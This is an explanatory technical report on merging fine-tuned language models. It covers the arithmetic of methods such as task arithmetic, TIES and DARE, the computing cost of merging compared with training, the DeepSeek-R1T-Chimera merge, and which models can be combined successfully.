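# Model merging and the public supply of fine-tuned models: costs, spread of capabilities and accumulation of changes

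## What is model merging, and what goes into a merge?

Model merging combines two or more trained neural networks into one new model by doing arithmetic on the corresponding numbers inside them. It involves no further training. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) contrasts it with ensembling, an older method that runs every model on every question and combines the answers. Each model added to an ensemble therefore increases the computation needed, whereas a merged model takes no more computation to run than any one of its sources. People who merge models hope the result will keep the skills of all the sources.

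### The materials

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what it does with any input. A mid-sized language model has several billion of them. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights, stored as a file or group of files that anyone with a copy can load, run or alter.

A base model is the released model from which a set of fine-tuned models starts. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Mistral's models are among the families that merging researchers use most. Fine-tuned models from the same family can have different bases. For example, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B are separate checkpoints, so their descendants do not share a base. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller body of data, such as medical papers or worked mathematics, to change its skills or behaviour. A published fine-tuned model is called a donor model when its weights go into a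 merge.

Many developers publish only their changes to a base model's weights, in a small file called an adapter that users apply to the base model. The usual method, LoRA, saves space by storing the change to each large matrix of weights as the product of two much thinner matrices. Quantization makes a copy of a model at lower numerical precision so that it fits on smaller hardware, and adds no new skill. Most derivatives (fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantizations) are on the Hub, a public repository that the company Hugging Face runs.

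### The arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave merging its basic unit, the task vector. This is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base model's weights. With W₀ for the base and Wᵢ for donor number i,

Δᵢ = Wᵢ − W₀

The subtraction runs weight by weight, so a model with seven billion weights has a task vector with seven billion entries. A task arithmetic merge adds the task vectors back onto the base. In the notation of Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*,

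W = W₀ + λ Σ αᵢ Δᵢ

Here Σ means the sum over all donors, αᵢ sets how much of donor i goes in, and λ scales the whole sum. With a single donor and both α and λ set to 1, the formula gives back that donor.

An example with three weights shows how merging works. Donor A's developer changed only the first weight, and donor B's developer changed the other two. All the merge settings are 1.

| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
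|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Donor A | 1.2 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Donor B | 1.0 | 1.7 | −0.4 |
| Task vector of A | +0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Task vector of B | 0 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Merge | 1.2 | 1.7 | −0.4 |

In this ideal case, the donors changed different weights, so the merge contains every change that either developer made, at full strength. Suppose instead that a donor C lowers the first weight to 0.8. Its change is −0.2 and A's is +0.2, so merging A and C returns the weight to its base value of 1.0, and the merge loses whatever A and C had each gained from changing it.

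Real donors fall somewhere in between. Ilharco and colleagues compared task vectors from different image-recognition tasks and found most pairs close to orthogonal, meaning that the products of the two changes at each weight add up to nearly zero. Such vectors don't oppose each other overall, but they can still change many individual weights in opposite directions.

A negative αᵢ subtracts a donor's task vector. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on toxic internet comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of the model's outputs that a classifier rated toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while its ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed.

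It may seem odd that adding differences between files should combine skills at all. Part of the explanation lies in how training works. Training lowers a model's error on some data, its loss, by nudging the weights against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If fine-tuning were one such nudge of size η, the task vector would be

Δᵢ = −η ∇Lᵢ(W₀)

where Lᵢ is the loss on donor i's data. Adding up the task vectors would then give exactly the nudge that training on everyone's data together would have given. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis, develops this reading of task vectors as approximate gradients. Actual fine-tuning takes many steps, and the gradient changes along the way, so the equality is only a rough guide. It also presupposes a common starting point W₀, which is one reason why donors with different bases do not usually combine.

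### Averaging, TIES and DARE

Plain averaging takes the mean of the donors' weights and makes no reference to the base:

W = (1/n) Σ Wᵢ

Substituting W₀ + Δᵢ for each Wᵢ turns the average into task arithmetic with λ = 1/n, so Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone call the two approaches equivalent in a sense in their 2025 conference tutorial, *Model Merging*. The practical difference is that averaging dilutes each change. Averaging A and B from the table gives (1.1, 1.85, −0.45), with every change at half strength. With ten donors, a change present in only one of them is reduced to a tenth of its strength.

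TIES ("trim, elect sign and merge"), introduced by Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) in *TIES-Merging*, is meant to reduce both dilution and cancellation. It first keeps only the largest changes in each task vector, typically the top 20%, and sets the rest to zero. The fine-tuned models tested in the paper did about as well without the other 80%. For each weight, TIES then adds up the remaining changes to find whether the total is positive or negative, and averages only the changes with that sign. If A raises a weight of 1.0 by 0.2 and C lowers it by 0.1, averaging the changes gives 1.05, adding them gives 1.1, and TIES gives 1.2 because it discards C's change. Yadav and colleagues found conflicting signs with only two donors, and more conflicts as the number rose to eleven.

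DARE, short for "drop and rescale", randomly thins out task vectors before another method combines them. In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) delete a share p of the changes and multiply the rest by 1/(1−p). At p = 0.9, one change in ten remains and becomes ten times as large. Each layer of a network adds up the effects of many weights, so this rescaling keeps the expected total the same. Thinning also makes donors less likely to change the same weight. If two donors each changed every weight, thinning both at p = 0.9 would leave them overlapping at about one weight in a hundred. DARE works because fine-tuning usually moves weights by less than about 0.002. It failed when a developer had instead continued a model's original training at length, which produced changes of up to about 0.03.

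### mergekit

Few people have to write code to merge models, because Arcee AI maintains a free tool, mergekit, that implements all the methods above and about a dozen others. The user writes a short settings file that names the donors, the base model if the method needs one, the method, and settings such as αᵢ. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tool can run on a personal laptop with limited memory and no graphics processor, because it loads only the blocks of weights that each step requires. The output is a complete model in a folder, along with a draft description page for the Hub. By 2024 people had used mergekit to make thousands of merges. It is still actively used and developed, and Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, an index of software projects, lists a code update on 22 October 2026.

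In one demonstration, Goddard and colleagues merged Meditron-7B, which a research group had trained on medical text, with Meta's chat version of Llama 2 7B. Both were built from the same Llama 2 base model, and Arcee had trained none of the three.

Besides adding and averaging weights, Arcee AI's *mergekit* can stack layers from different models into a larger one, which hobbyists call "frankenmerging". The popular Goliath-120b was made this way. The tool's documentation also describes how to extract an approximate adapter from a full fine-tuned model, and how to chain merges so that the output of one becomes an input to the next.

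### From model soups to the leaderboard

Raffel and colleagues trace weight averaging to 1988, when the statistician David Ruppert averaged successive steps of a single optimisation run. The current wave of work began with *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022). Developers commonly fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the best version and discard the rest. *Model soups* instead averaged the versions' weights. A uniform average of 72 versions of CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, scored 79.97% on the ImageNet recognition test, slightly below the best single version's 80.38%. A "greedy soup", which adds a version only if doing so does not lower the score on held-out images, scored 81.03%.

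The models in those soups all came from one team working on one task. Task arithmetic, introduced later the same year, extended merging to models from other teams and tasks. Ilharco and colleagues searched the Hub for models compatible with T5-base, a Google language model, and found 427 candidates. They tried adding each one's task vector to their own fine-tuned models and kept whichever helped most. The average gain was only half a point, but people merging models today still search through what strangers have published and add what works.

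Hobbyists had separately started merging models. By September 2022 they were blending versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion to get art styles they liked. An early-2024 post by Jacob Morrison and a co-author in the newsletter Interconnects describes the practice spreading to language models and quotes an explanation of its appeal. Merging takes a few clicks, whereas "Training new models is hard, and so very few people do it".

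Developers submitted these merges to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that Hugging Face launched in 2023. A merge that Yu and colleagues made using DARE ranked first among models with seven billion weights. Another well-known entry, NeuralBeagle14-7B, combined fourteen sets of weights. Some people who trained their own models objected. In Hugging Face's *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models*, a discussion thread, one developer complained of doing a full fine-tune only for someone else to merge the result and go straight to the top. Staff declined to create a separate ranking but added a "merge" label. They later hid correctly labelled merges from the default view, as they explained in Hugging Face's *Merge tags for MoE models*.

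Merges passed on faults as well as skills. A user in another Hugging Face discussion suspected that Marcoroni-7B-v3, a popular donor, owed part of its score to training on test questions. By then, the community had used it in many other merges, which stayed on the leaderboard after the donor disappeared from the Hub. The leaderboard evaluated more than 11,000 models, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page, and a post by burtenshaw on the site declared it retired in March 2025.

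During a later dispute about unlabelled entries, in Hugging Face's *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, a member of the leaderboard team agreed that merging differs from "actually training a big model and spending the compute on that". The merging formula shows the difference exactly. It combines a base that one developer trained, task vectors that other developers trained, and a few coefficients. The person doing the merging contributes only the coefficients and the choice of donors. Those choices can matter a good deal, as the greedy soup shows, and a good choice sometimes yields a merge that outscores every donor, but they select and blend what earlier training produced.

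It is less clear how to divide the credit between the base and the donors. Yu and colleagues found that they could delete much of a task vector without harm, and they argue from this that fine-tuning mostly unlocks abilities the base already had. If they are right, a donor's developer may have contributed less than the donor's scores suggest, and the base's developer more. Either way, the person doing the merging adds no knowledge, because everything useful in a merge was something that someone paid to train into the base or a donor.

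## What does a merge cost, and who has already paid the rest?

The person who makes a merge pays only a small part of what went into it. The full cost of merging two donors is

C = P + F₁ + F₂ + D + K + A + T

P is the cost of pretraining the base model, which is the first and longest stage of its training and uses general text. F₁ and F₂ are the costs of fine-tuning the two donor models. D is the cost of finding and checking donors, K of choosing the coefficients, A of the arithmetic, and T of testing the result.

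P, F₁ and F₂ are sunk costs, so a later user of the result need not pay them again. The marginal cost of another merge is only D + K + A + T. Published weights are also a non-rival good, because one person's download doesn't reduce the supply for anyone else. The same base and donors can therefore go into any number of merges. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOMERGE*, put the number of merged language models on the Hub at more than 38,000.

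### One merge of an eight-billion-weight model

A task arithmetic merge of two donors takes about six operations per weight: two subtractions to find the changes, two multiplications to scale them, and two additions to put them back on the base. For a model with eight billion weights that makes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) = 4.8 × 10¹⁰ operations

Fine-tuning also takes about six operations per weight, but for every token of training text, a token being a word or part of a word. Two of the six go on the model's prediction and four on working out how each weight should change. Fully fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens therefore takes

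6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

A merge takes about as much arithmetic as training the same model on one token, roughly six operations per parameter. The ratio of training to merging is therefore about the number of training tokens, whatever the size of the model. Training on a hundred million tokens takes about a hundred million times as much arithmetic as a merge, and a small fine-tune on a million tokens takes about a million times as much. Training a LoRA adapter instead of the full model saves roughly a third of the operations, which hardly matters on this scale.

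Pretraining takes far more computation still. *Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ operations per weight, compared with six for the merge. For a model with eight billion weights, that is 8 × 10²² to 8 × 10²⁴ operations.

The merge takes no more than half a second on a processor that does 10¹¹ operations a second, which an ordinary laptop can manage. Moving the files takes much longer. At the usual two bytes per weight, each model is 16 gigabytes, so the base and two donors come to 48 gigabytes and the merged model adds another 16. A drive that moves two gigabytes a second reads and writes all this in about half a minute. Downloading the three inputs over a 100-megabit connection takes a little over an hour.

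Merging also takes relatively little memory, because mergekit never holds a whole model at once. Goddard and colleagues also hosted a version of the tool on Hugging Face's site, using an A100, a data-centre GPU. Users uploaded a settings file and pressed a button, and the hosted tool downloaded the models, did the half-second of arithmetic and sent the finished model straight to the Hub.

In *MERGE³*, Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025) built and tested long series of merges of seven-billion-weight models on a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. Using a 20-question test, they completed about 17 merges an hour, or roughly three and a half minutes each. That time includes loading the model and answering the questions, so the merging alone must take less.

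### What the ratio leaves out

Fine-tuning at this scale is inexpensive, despite the factor of a hundred million. A data-centre GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish the 100-million-token run in under three and a half hours. At a few dollars an hour, renting it would cost about ten dollars. Pretraining the base on the same GPU would take between six and six hundred years.

So merging a donor of this size saves little computing. It saves more on everything else that went into the donor: collecting and cleaning the data, the failed runs, and the skill to tell a good run from a bad one. Goddard and colleagues note that training models to respond well requires human preference data that is "often unattainable for most teams". A merge can pass on some of the effect of such data even if the data's owner never published it.

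The saving also depends entirely on the donors already existing. Suppose someone needs a model with two skills and has 100 million tokens of training data for each. Training two donors takes 9.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, the same as fine-tuning one model on both sets of data, and merging them adds a trivial amount. Training separately therefore saves no computation, though there can be other reasons to do it, for instance if two organisations can't share their data. People who merge ready-made donors save computation because other developers had their own reasons to train and publish them.

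| Item | Who pays | Operations in the eight-billion-weight example |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the base | The base's developer (sunk) | 8 × 10²² to 8 × 10²⁴ |
| Training two donors on 100 million tokens each | The donors' developers (sunk) | 9.6 × 10¹⁸, plus the data |
| Finding and checking donors | The person merging | None if published scores suffice; about 5 × 10¹⁵ for each donor tested |
| Choosing coefficients | The person merging | None with standard settings; 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ for an automated search |
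| The arithmetic | The person merging | 4.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Testing the merge | The person merging | About 5 × 10¹⁵ for 1,000 questions |

### Testing costs more than merging

The table's testing figures follow from the cost of running a model, which is about two operations per weight for each token. If a test has 1,000 questions and the average answer runs to 300 tokens, one pass through it takes

2 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁵) = 4.8 × 10¹⁵ operations

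Testing a merge thus takes about a hundred thousand times as much arithmetic as making it. Testing a donor takes as much arithmetic as testing a merge, so someone with ten possible donors would need to run ten such tests before merging. Most people instead rely on scores published by developers and leaderboards, which again leaves the computing to others. They then risk picking a donor whose developer trained it on the test questions, as one user suspected of Marcoroni-7B-v3.

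Skipping the final test is riskier. Goddard and colleagues used four methods to merge Meditron-7B with Llama 2's chat model. On one set of medical exam questions, the four merges scored between 27.6% and 36.9%. The chat model alone, which anyone could have downloaded, scored 35.5%, and two of the merges scored lower than that. No one could have known this from the settings files.

The settings within a single method can matter even more. Lu and colleagues used TIES to merge two self-driving models, one trained on city roads and the other on country roads. When they kept half of each donor's changes, the merged model had less than 7% of either donor's performance, whatever coefficients they used. Keeping 80% produced, with one choice of coefficients, a merged model that beat the city donor at city driving. Language models were less sensitive to these settings in the same experiments.

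### When merging stops being nearly free

A person merging two donors can try a handful of coefficients by hand, but ten donors with five possible values for each coefficient give nearly ten million combinations, and each trial needs its own test. People who want the best merge therefore automate the search, which multiplies the compute needed for testing. If a search tries n merges and each test uses t tokens, testing takes 2Nnt operations for a model with N weights, the same as fine-tuning that model on nt/3 tokens.

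Takuya Akiba and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI made this approach well known in 2024, when they searched for a merged model that could do mathematics in Japanese. Their evolutionary method starts with a population of merge settings, builds and tests a model from each, keeps the settings that score best, and mixes and alters those to get the next generation. Mencattini and colleagues put the budget at 1,000 merges, each tested on 1,000 questions, and estimate that the testing took about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. By the formula above, at 300 tokens an answer, fine-tuning on 100 million tokens takes the same amount of computation. At that budget, merging no longer saves computation over fine-tuning, although the search still needs only test questions and not a training set.

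Such a search is hardly practical on a gaming graphics card. The RTX 4090 got through only eight merges in twelve hours when each was tested on 1,000 questions, so 1,000 merges would take about 62 days.

Mencattini and colleagues cut the cost in two ways. They try only 175 merges, and they test each on 20 to 100 questions chosen at random. To make up for the short test they borrow item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. It gives each model a list of abilities g, and each question a list of required abilities a and a difficulty b. The chance of a correct answer is then

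p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a·g + b))

where a·g is large if the model is strong in what the question requires. They assume that a merge's abilities are a weighted mix of its donors' abilities, estimate the weights of that mix from the few questions the merge did answer, and use the formula to predict its answers to the rest.

The whole search takes between 10 and 21 hours on the one card and about 7.7 × 10¹⁶ operations, a fiftieth as many as Sakana AI's. Those hours exclude a one-off step in which each donor answers the full set of questions, which takes the card about an hour and a half per thousand questions. Part of the method's saving comes from evaluations that Hugging Face had already paid for, since the values of a and b for each question come from the published results of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

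Shorter searches find worse merges. Sakana AI's model got 49% of the Japanese mathematics questions right. The best merge from the short searches got 42% when the search used 100 test questions and 34% when it used 20. Mencattini and colleagues say their method preserves performance, which overstates these results, though their merges did beat both the donor models and merges made with standard methods.

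Lu and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a simple statistical model to the results so far to choose the next settings to try. Their program, AutoMerge, can also pick a different merging method for each part of a network. To save time, it measures the merge's loss on sample data instead of running full benchmarks. Merging a Llama 2 7B coding model with a chat model this way took 200 rounds and 31 hours on a server with four RTX 3090 cards. Fully fine-tuning the chat model on code took 83 hours, and the merge did as well or slightly better on every coding test. It's a real saving, but the 31 hours don't include training the coding model, which somebody else had done.

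It is also unclear whether AutoMerge's search was worth running. Averaged over the benchmarks, the model it produced scored 105.3% of the coding donor's level on coding and 103.6% of the chat donor's on following instructions. A merge with standard settings and no search had scored 104.7% and 101.1%. The search helped more on image classifiers, raising the merged model from 79% to 91% of one donor's level and from 83% to 85% of the other's.

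The most recent of these searches also took the least wall-clock time. In *EvoGM*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) train two small networks on the record of past trials. One turns poor coefficients into ones resembling the best found so far, and the other does the reverse as a check. After each round, the best merges replace the original donors. Running the small networks takes very little compute, and testing the merges takes up nearly all the time. With ten fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B as donors, they tested 160 merges for each of eight benchmarks, 1,280 in all. This took 6.4 hours on Huawei's Ascend 910 data-centre chips, with many tests able to run in parallel.

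| Search | Merges tested | Test for each merge | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI | 1,000 | 1,000 questions | 62 days on one RTX 4090 (estimate) | 49% on Japanese mathematics |
| Mencattini and colleagues | 175 | 20 to 100 questions | 10 to 21 hours on one RTX 4090 | 34% to 42% on the same subject |
| Lu and colleagues | 200 | Loss on sample data | 31 hours on a server with four RTX 3090s | 105% and 104% of the donors' levels |
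| Jiang and colleagues | 1,280 | Up to 200 questions | 6.4 hours on Ascend 910 chips | Average score of 0.603 |

The search made a large difference to the merge, which averaged 0.603, compared with 0.513 for plain task arithmetic on the same ten donors. But the best single donor scored 0.600, almost as high as the merge, and finding it takes ten tests instead of six hours of searching.

When a test is short, the winning merge may also merely suit its particular questions, and this becomes more likely as more merges are tried. In an experiment with smaller models, Jiang and colleagues had just 70 questions to search with on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. The winning merge scored 42.9% on those questions, compared with 38.6% for the best single donor. On 1,000 new questions, it scored 22.4%, slightly below the donor's 23.2%. Anyone who runs a search therefore has to set aside fresh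 questions for a final test, which adds to the cost.

### DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera

The gap between sunk and marginal costs is widest in very large models. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. It released R1, a version trained to reason at length before answering, in January 2025, and V3-0324, an improved V3 that answers more directly, in March. Klagges and colleagues at the German firm TNG Technology Consulting wanted R1's reasoning without its long-windedness, so they merged R1 and V3-0324 into a model called DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera.

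All three DeepSeek models are mixtures of experts. Most of their layers contain 256 small sub-networks, the routed experts, and a router selects eight of them for each token. Only about 37 billion of the 671 billion weights are at work at any one time. The weights sit in 91,991 separate blocks, or tensors, and Klagges and colleagues merged block by block. For each block they chose to merge, the new version is

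W = λ₁ W(V3-0324) + λ₂ W(R1), with λ₁ + λ₂ = 1

All other blocks come unchanged from V3-0324. Blending every block or only the routed experts, in varying proportions, never produced a broken model. Some traits changed gradually with the proportions and others suddenly. Models with less than about 50.4% R1 generally didn't produce the marker that ends R1's reasoning, while those with more usually did.

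The Chimera takes its routed experts from R1 and everything else from V3-0324. Because λ₂ is 1 for the experts, the formula reduces to copying, and the merge needed hardly any arithmetic. It took one pass through the files, with no fine-tuning afterwards. At eight bits per weight, each parent is about 670 gigabytes, but an average block has only about seven million weights and fits easily in a phone's memory. Anyone with two terabytes of disk space could assemble the same model on a laptop.

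Klagges and colleagues tested their merges on two servers, one with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs and one with eight AMD MI325X GPUs. The Nvidia server has about 750 gigabytes of GPU memory, barely more than a merged model's weights occupy. TNG's main expense was therefore access to such servers for long enough to compare dozens of candidates.

DeepSeek did far more computation than TNG. The low end of Klagges and colleagues' range for pretraining, 10¹³ operations per weight, is the better guide for a model that uses so few of its weights at a time. At that rate, pretraining V3 would have taken about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, not counting the later training that produced R1 and V3-0324. The merge would have taken about 2 × 10¹² operations, or three per weight, even if TNG had blended every block.

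The Chimera performed at about R1's level while producing roughly 40% fewer tokens, which makes it correspondingly cheaper to run. The evidence for comparable performance is fairly thin, since Klagges and colleagues mainly measure it by averaging scores on two short tests, AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems) and MT-Bench (a conversation test). They also cite an earlier comparison in which fine-tuning a model to answer briefly saved more tokens than merging did. Users seem to have found the Chimera good enough. By late May 2025 it was processing close to five billion tokens a day on Chutes, a hosting platform, and TNG was running it in-house in place of R1.

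## Which fine-tuned models can be merged with each other?

TNG could blend R1 and V3-0324 in any proportion and still get a working model because DeepSeek had built both on the same base. The same arithmetic would also run without an error message on two models of the same shape with unrelated bases, but the merged model would very likely produce nonsense.

### Why a shared base matters

Every setting of a network's weights has a loss, so one can draw a straight line between two donors and measure the loss along it:

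W(t) = (1 − t) W_A + t W_B, with t running from 0 to 1

At t = ½ this is the plain average. The loss barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the loss of the worse donor. If the barrier is close to zero, the donors have linear mode connectivity, and any blend of them should work. Song and Zheng call a shared pretrained starting point the single most important factor in achieving this connectivity.

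Part of the reason is distance. If M is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change, then

L(average) − ½ [L(W_A) + L(W_B)] ≤ (M/8) ‖W_A − W_B‖²

where L is the loss and ‖W_A − W_B‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the donors' weights. Donors twice as far apart can lose up to four times as much. The formula sets only a ceiling, and a merge may do much better. But fine-tuning moves weights very little, so fine-tunes of one checkpoint start with a low ceiling and usually stay in one broad region of low loss.

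The other part of the reason is that a network's internal units have no natural order. Swapping two units in a layer, along with the weights leading into and out of them, doesn't change the network's behaviour. A layer of ten units has more than three million equivalent orderings, and separate training runs end up with unrelated ones.

Suppose network A has two inputs and two units. The first unit passes on the first input, the second unit passes on the second input, and the output is three times the first unit minus twice the second. Network B does the same calculation with its units swapped.

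| | Output for input (1, 0) | Output for input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 3 | −2 |
| Network B | 3 | −2 |
| Average of their weights | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the averaged network, each unit takes half of each input and counts for half of the output. The two inputs give the same result, so the averaged network loses the skill that both original networks had. Fine-tuning avoids this because pretraining has already given each unit a role, and small changes to the weights rarely disturb it.

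### Shape, vocabulary and chat format

Models can be merged weight by weight only if they have the same number of layers and the same width, so a model with 8 billion weights cannot be added directly to one with 70 billion. *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, also requires the same tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens and numbers them. Each number picks out a row of the model's first matrix. If token 500 is "cat" in one model and "tax" in another, averaging row 500 blends two unrelated words. Fine-tunes that only add a few tokens are less of a problem, because mergekit can build a combined vocabulary.

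Chat format doesn't affect the arithmetic of merging, so a mismatch is easy to miss. Developers train chat models on conversations with markers for the start and end of each turn, and two developers working from the same base may choose different markers. A merge of their models may respond properly to only one format, or keep generating text after its answer is complete. The missing end-of-reasoning marker in some of TNG's blends was a similar problem.

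Adapters need one further precaution. For two LoRA adapters with changes B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, averaging the thin matrices separately gives

¼ (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = ¼ (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last two terms pair half of one adapter with half of the other, combinations that neither developer trained. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) therefore advise multiplying the two halves of each adapter together before merging.

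### Neighbouring versions of a base

Bases can also be closely related without being identical. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) measured how close they need to be, using published pretraining snapshots of OLMo 2 7B, an open model. They fine-tuned five snapshots on the same mathematics data and added each resulting task vector to the other snapshots. The table gives the last snapshot's scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

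| Task vector added to the last snapshot | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5% |
| From 300,000 steps into general pretraining | 19.6% |
| From 600,000 steps | 17.3% |
| From the end of general pretraining, at 929,000 steps | 70.3% |
| From halfway through a short final stage on better data | 77.1% |
| Its own (direct fine-tuning) | 75.5% |

All five snapshots come from one training run and share an architecture and tokenizer, but adding task vectors from the early snapshots to the final model still ruined its performance. Adding the task vector from the latest snapshot worked as well as fine-tuning the final model directly.

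Some commercial releases are similar enough to merge. Lin and colleagues took the changes that turned Llama 3.0 8B into a chat model and added them to the untuned Llama 3.1 8B. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 36.4% to 83.3%, slightly above the 80.5% of Meta's Llama 3.1 chat model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored only 29.9%, compared with 50.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 chat model and 28.8% for the old chat model, so the transfer seems to have carried over the old model's limits too.

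Cao and colleagues repeated this with the 70-billion-weight versions and report that the transferred model reached about 95% of the newer chat model's performance. But it averaged 75.9 across their twelve benchmarks, slightly below the 76.2 of the old Llama 3 chat model, which anyone could already download. The old skills survived the move to a new base almost intact, but the new base didn't raise the average score.

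Models fine-tuned from an old version of a base model can be merged with models fine-tuned from a new version, as long as the old changes still work when added to the new version. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.0 chat model on Turkish and added the change to the Llama 3.1 chat model, whose score on a Turkish knowledge test rose from 27.7% to 43.2%. The score for Malagasy rose by almost five points, but the score for Sinhala fell slightly because the newer chat model was already better at Sinhala than the fine-tuned older one.

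### Separately trained bases

Merging is less likely to work when the models' bases come from separate pretraining runs. In *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) used two image models with the same architecture but different training images. Adding task vectors from one to the other lowered average accuracy on eight recognition tasks from 62.2% to 54.2%. The two models grouped images in similar ways, but their individual units didn't correspond.

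Son and colleagues try to translate the task vector first. Each training step changes a layer's weights by −η gᵀx, where x is the layer's input, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output and η is the step size. A task vector is roughly a sum of such products, so it needs translating on both the input and the output side. They run a few labelled examples through both bases, find the rotations that best match up the inputs (R_in) and the gradients (R_out), and compute

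Δ_B = R_outᵀ Δ_A R_in

With five examples per class, this raised the average to 80.0%. Fine-tuning the second model directly gave 92.9%, so translation recovered a little under 60% of the possible gain. It recovered 54% between models of different widths and about 47% between models that differed in both width and depth.

Earlier methods did less well in the same comparison. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) reorders units to match and reached only 63.7%, which suggests that separately trained models differ by more than the order of their units. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) discards changes that go against the new model's gradients, and reached 70.8%. *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (2025) had already applied rotation to image models. Translation also helped with the only language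 models in Son and colleagues' tests, T5 encoders, which process text but don't generate it.

The best evidence for models that generate text comes from *Transport and Merge* by Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), who merge large language models into small ones. They run the same texts through both models and record how strongly each unit responds. They then use a technique called optimal transport to approximate each of the small model's units with a mixture of the large model's units. Finally, they blend a little of the translated weights, typically 5% to 15%, into the small model's most active units.

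Merging Llama 3 8B into a Malaysian model with one billion weights raised its average on a Malay knowledge test from 41.7% to 44.5%, and further training raised it to 46.5%. When the source was a Llama model with one billion weights, the result after training was 45.9%, so the larger model's extra knowledge accounts for very little of the gain. On a four-option Cantonese test, the score rose from 25.3% to 27.4%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A medical merge gained nothing until Cui and colleagues trained it further. The method improves small models modestly, but it is still far from letting people freely combine Llama and Qwen models.

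### Donors trained for too long

A donor with the right base can still merge badly. Horoi and colleagues fine-tuned an image model on eight tasks and the language model T5-Base on seven. They made eleven versions of each donor, trained for between 2 and 2,048 steps, and merged donors trained for the same number of steps.

| | After 256 steps | After 2,048 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Image donors, each on its own task | 88.4% | 90.0% |
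| Task arithmetic merge of all eight | 72.7% | 69.8% |
| Language donors, each on its own task | 78.2% | 81.9% |
| Task arithmetic merge of all seven | 73.7% | 70.1% |

As the donors were trained for longer, they improved but merges of them got worse. Merges of image adapters declined most. With TIES, their accuracy fell from 66.9% at 128 training steps to 50.7% at 2,048. Larger versions of T5, with up to three billion weights, showed the same pattern. Only plain averaging of fully fine-tuned donors held steady, but it did worse than task arithmetic throughout.

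Horoi and colleagues trace the damage to memorisation. They trained 40 copies of the image model on each dataset, leaving out different examples each time, and compared confidence on each example between copies that had trained on it and copies that had not. The difference never exceeded 0.01 for easy examples, but for the hardest it grew from 0.21 at step 256 to 0.45 at step 2,048. Late training therefore consists largely of learning unusual examples one at a time, through changes that don't help with other tasks and that conflict with other donors' changes. Over half of the examples that the donors got right and the merges got wrong were among the hardest 30%. However, leaving the hard examples out of training altogether made merges worse, so the remedy is to stop training sooner.

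Training of each T5 donor model stopped when its accuracy on held-out questions levelled off, after 485 steps on average. These donors scored 82.3%, as high as donors trained for 2,048 steps, and their merge scored 75.0%, compared with 70.1% for the merge of the longer-trained donors.

The step counts won't carry over to today's chat models, since the experiments used small models, mostly on tasks with short fixed answers, and merged seven or eight donors at once. If the pattern does hold for larger models, it is a problem for anyone who relies on public donors. Developers naturally publish the checkpoint with the best score, which may merge less well than an earlier one. Horoi and colleagues suggest publishing both.

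### Donors trained by reinforcement learning

Many recent donors were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This tends to change fewer weights than training on written examples. Among the donors with seven billion weights in *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), those trained by reinforcement learning had changed 14% to 53% of their base's weights, while those trained on examples had changed 78% and 97%. Donors with fewer changed weights should merge better because their changes should collide less often.

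Wu and colleagues found the opposite. They averaged two public donors that different developers had trained by reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The donors scored 72.5% and 80.1% on MATH, but their average scored 63.0%, well below the base's 71.5%. Two other donors, fine-tuned from the same base on examples, scored 71.5% and 45.5%, and their average scored 71.9%. Wu and colleagues also designed a merging method that resolves each conflict over a weight in favour of the donor more sensitive to that weight. It raised the first merge's score to 70.8%, still below the base's.

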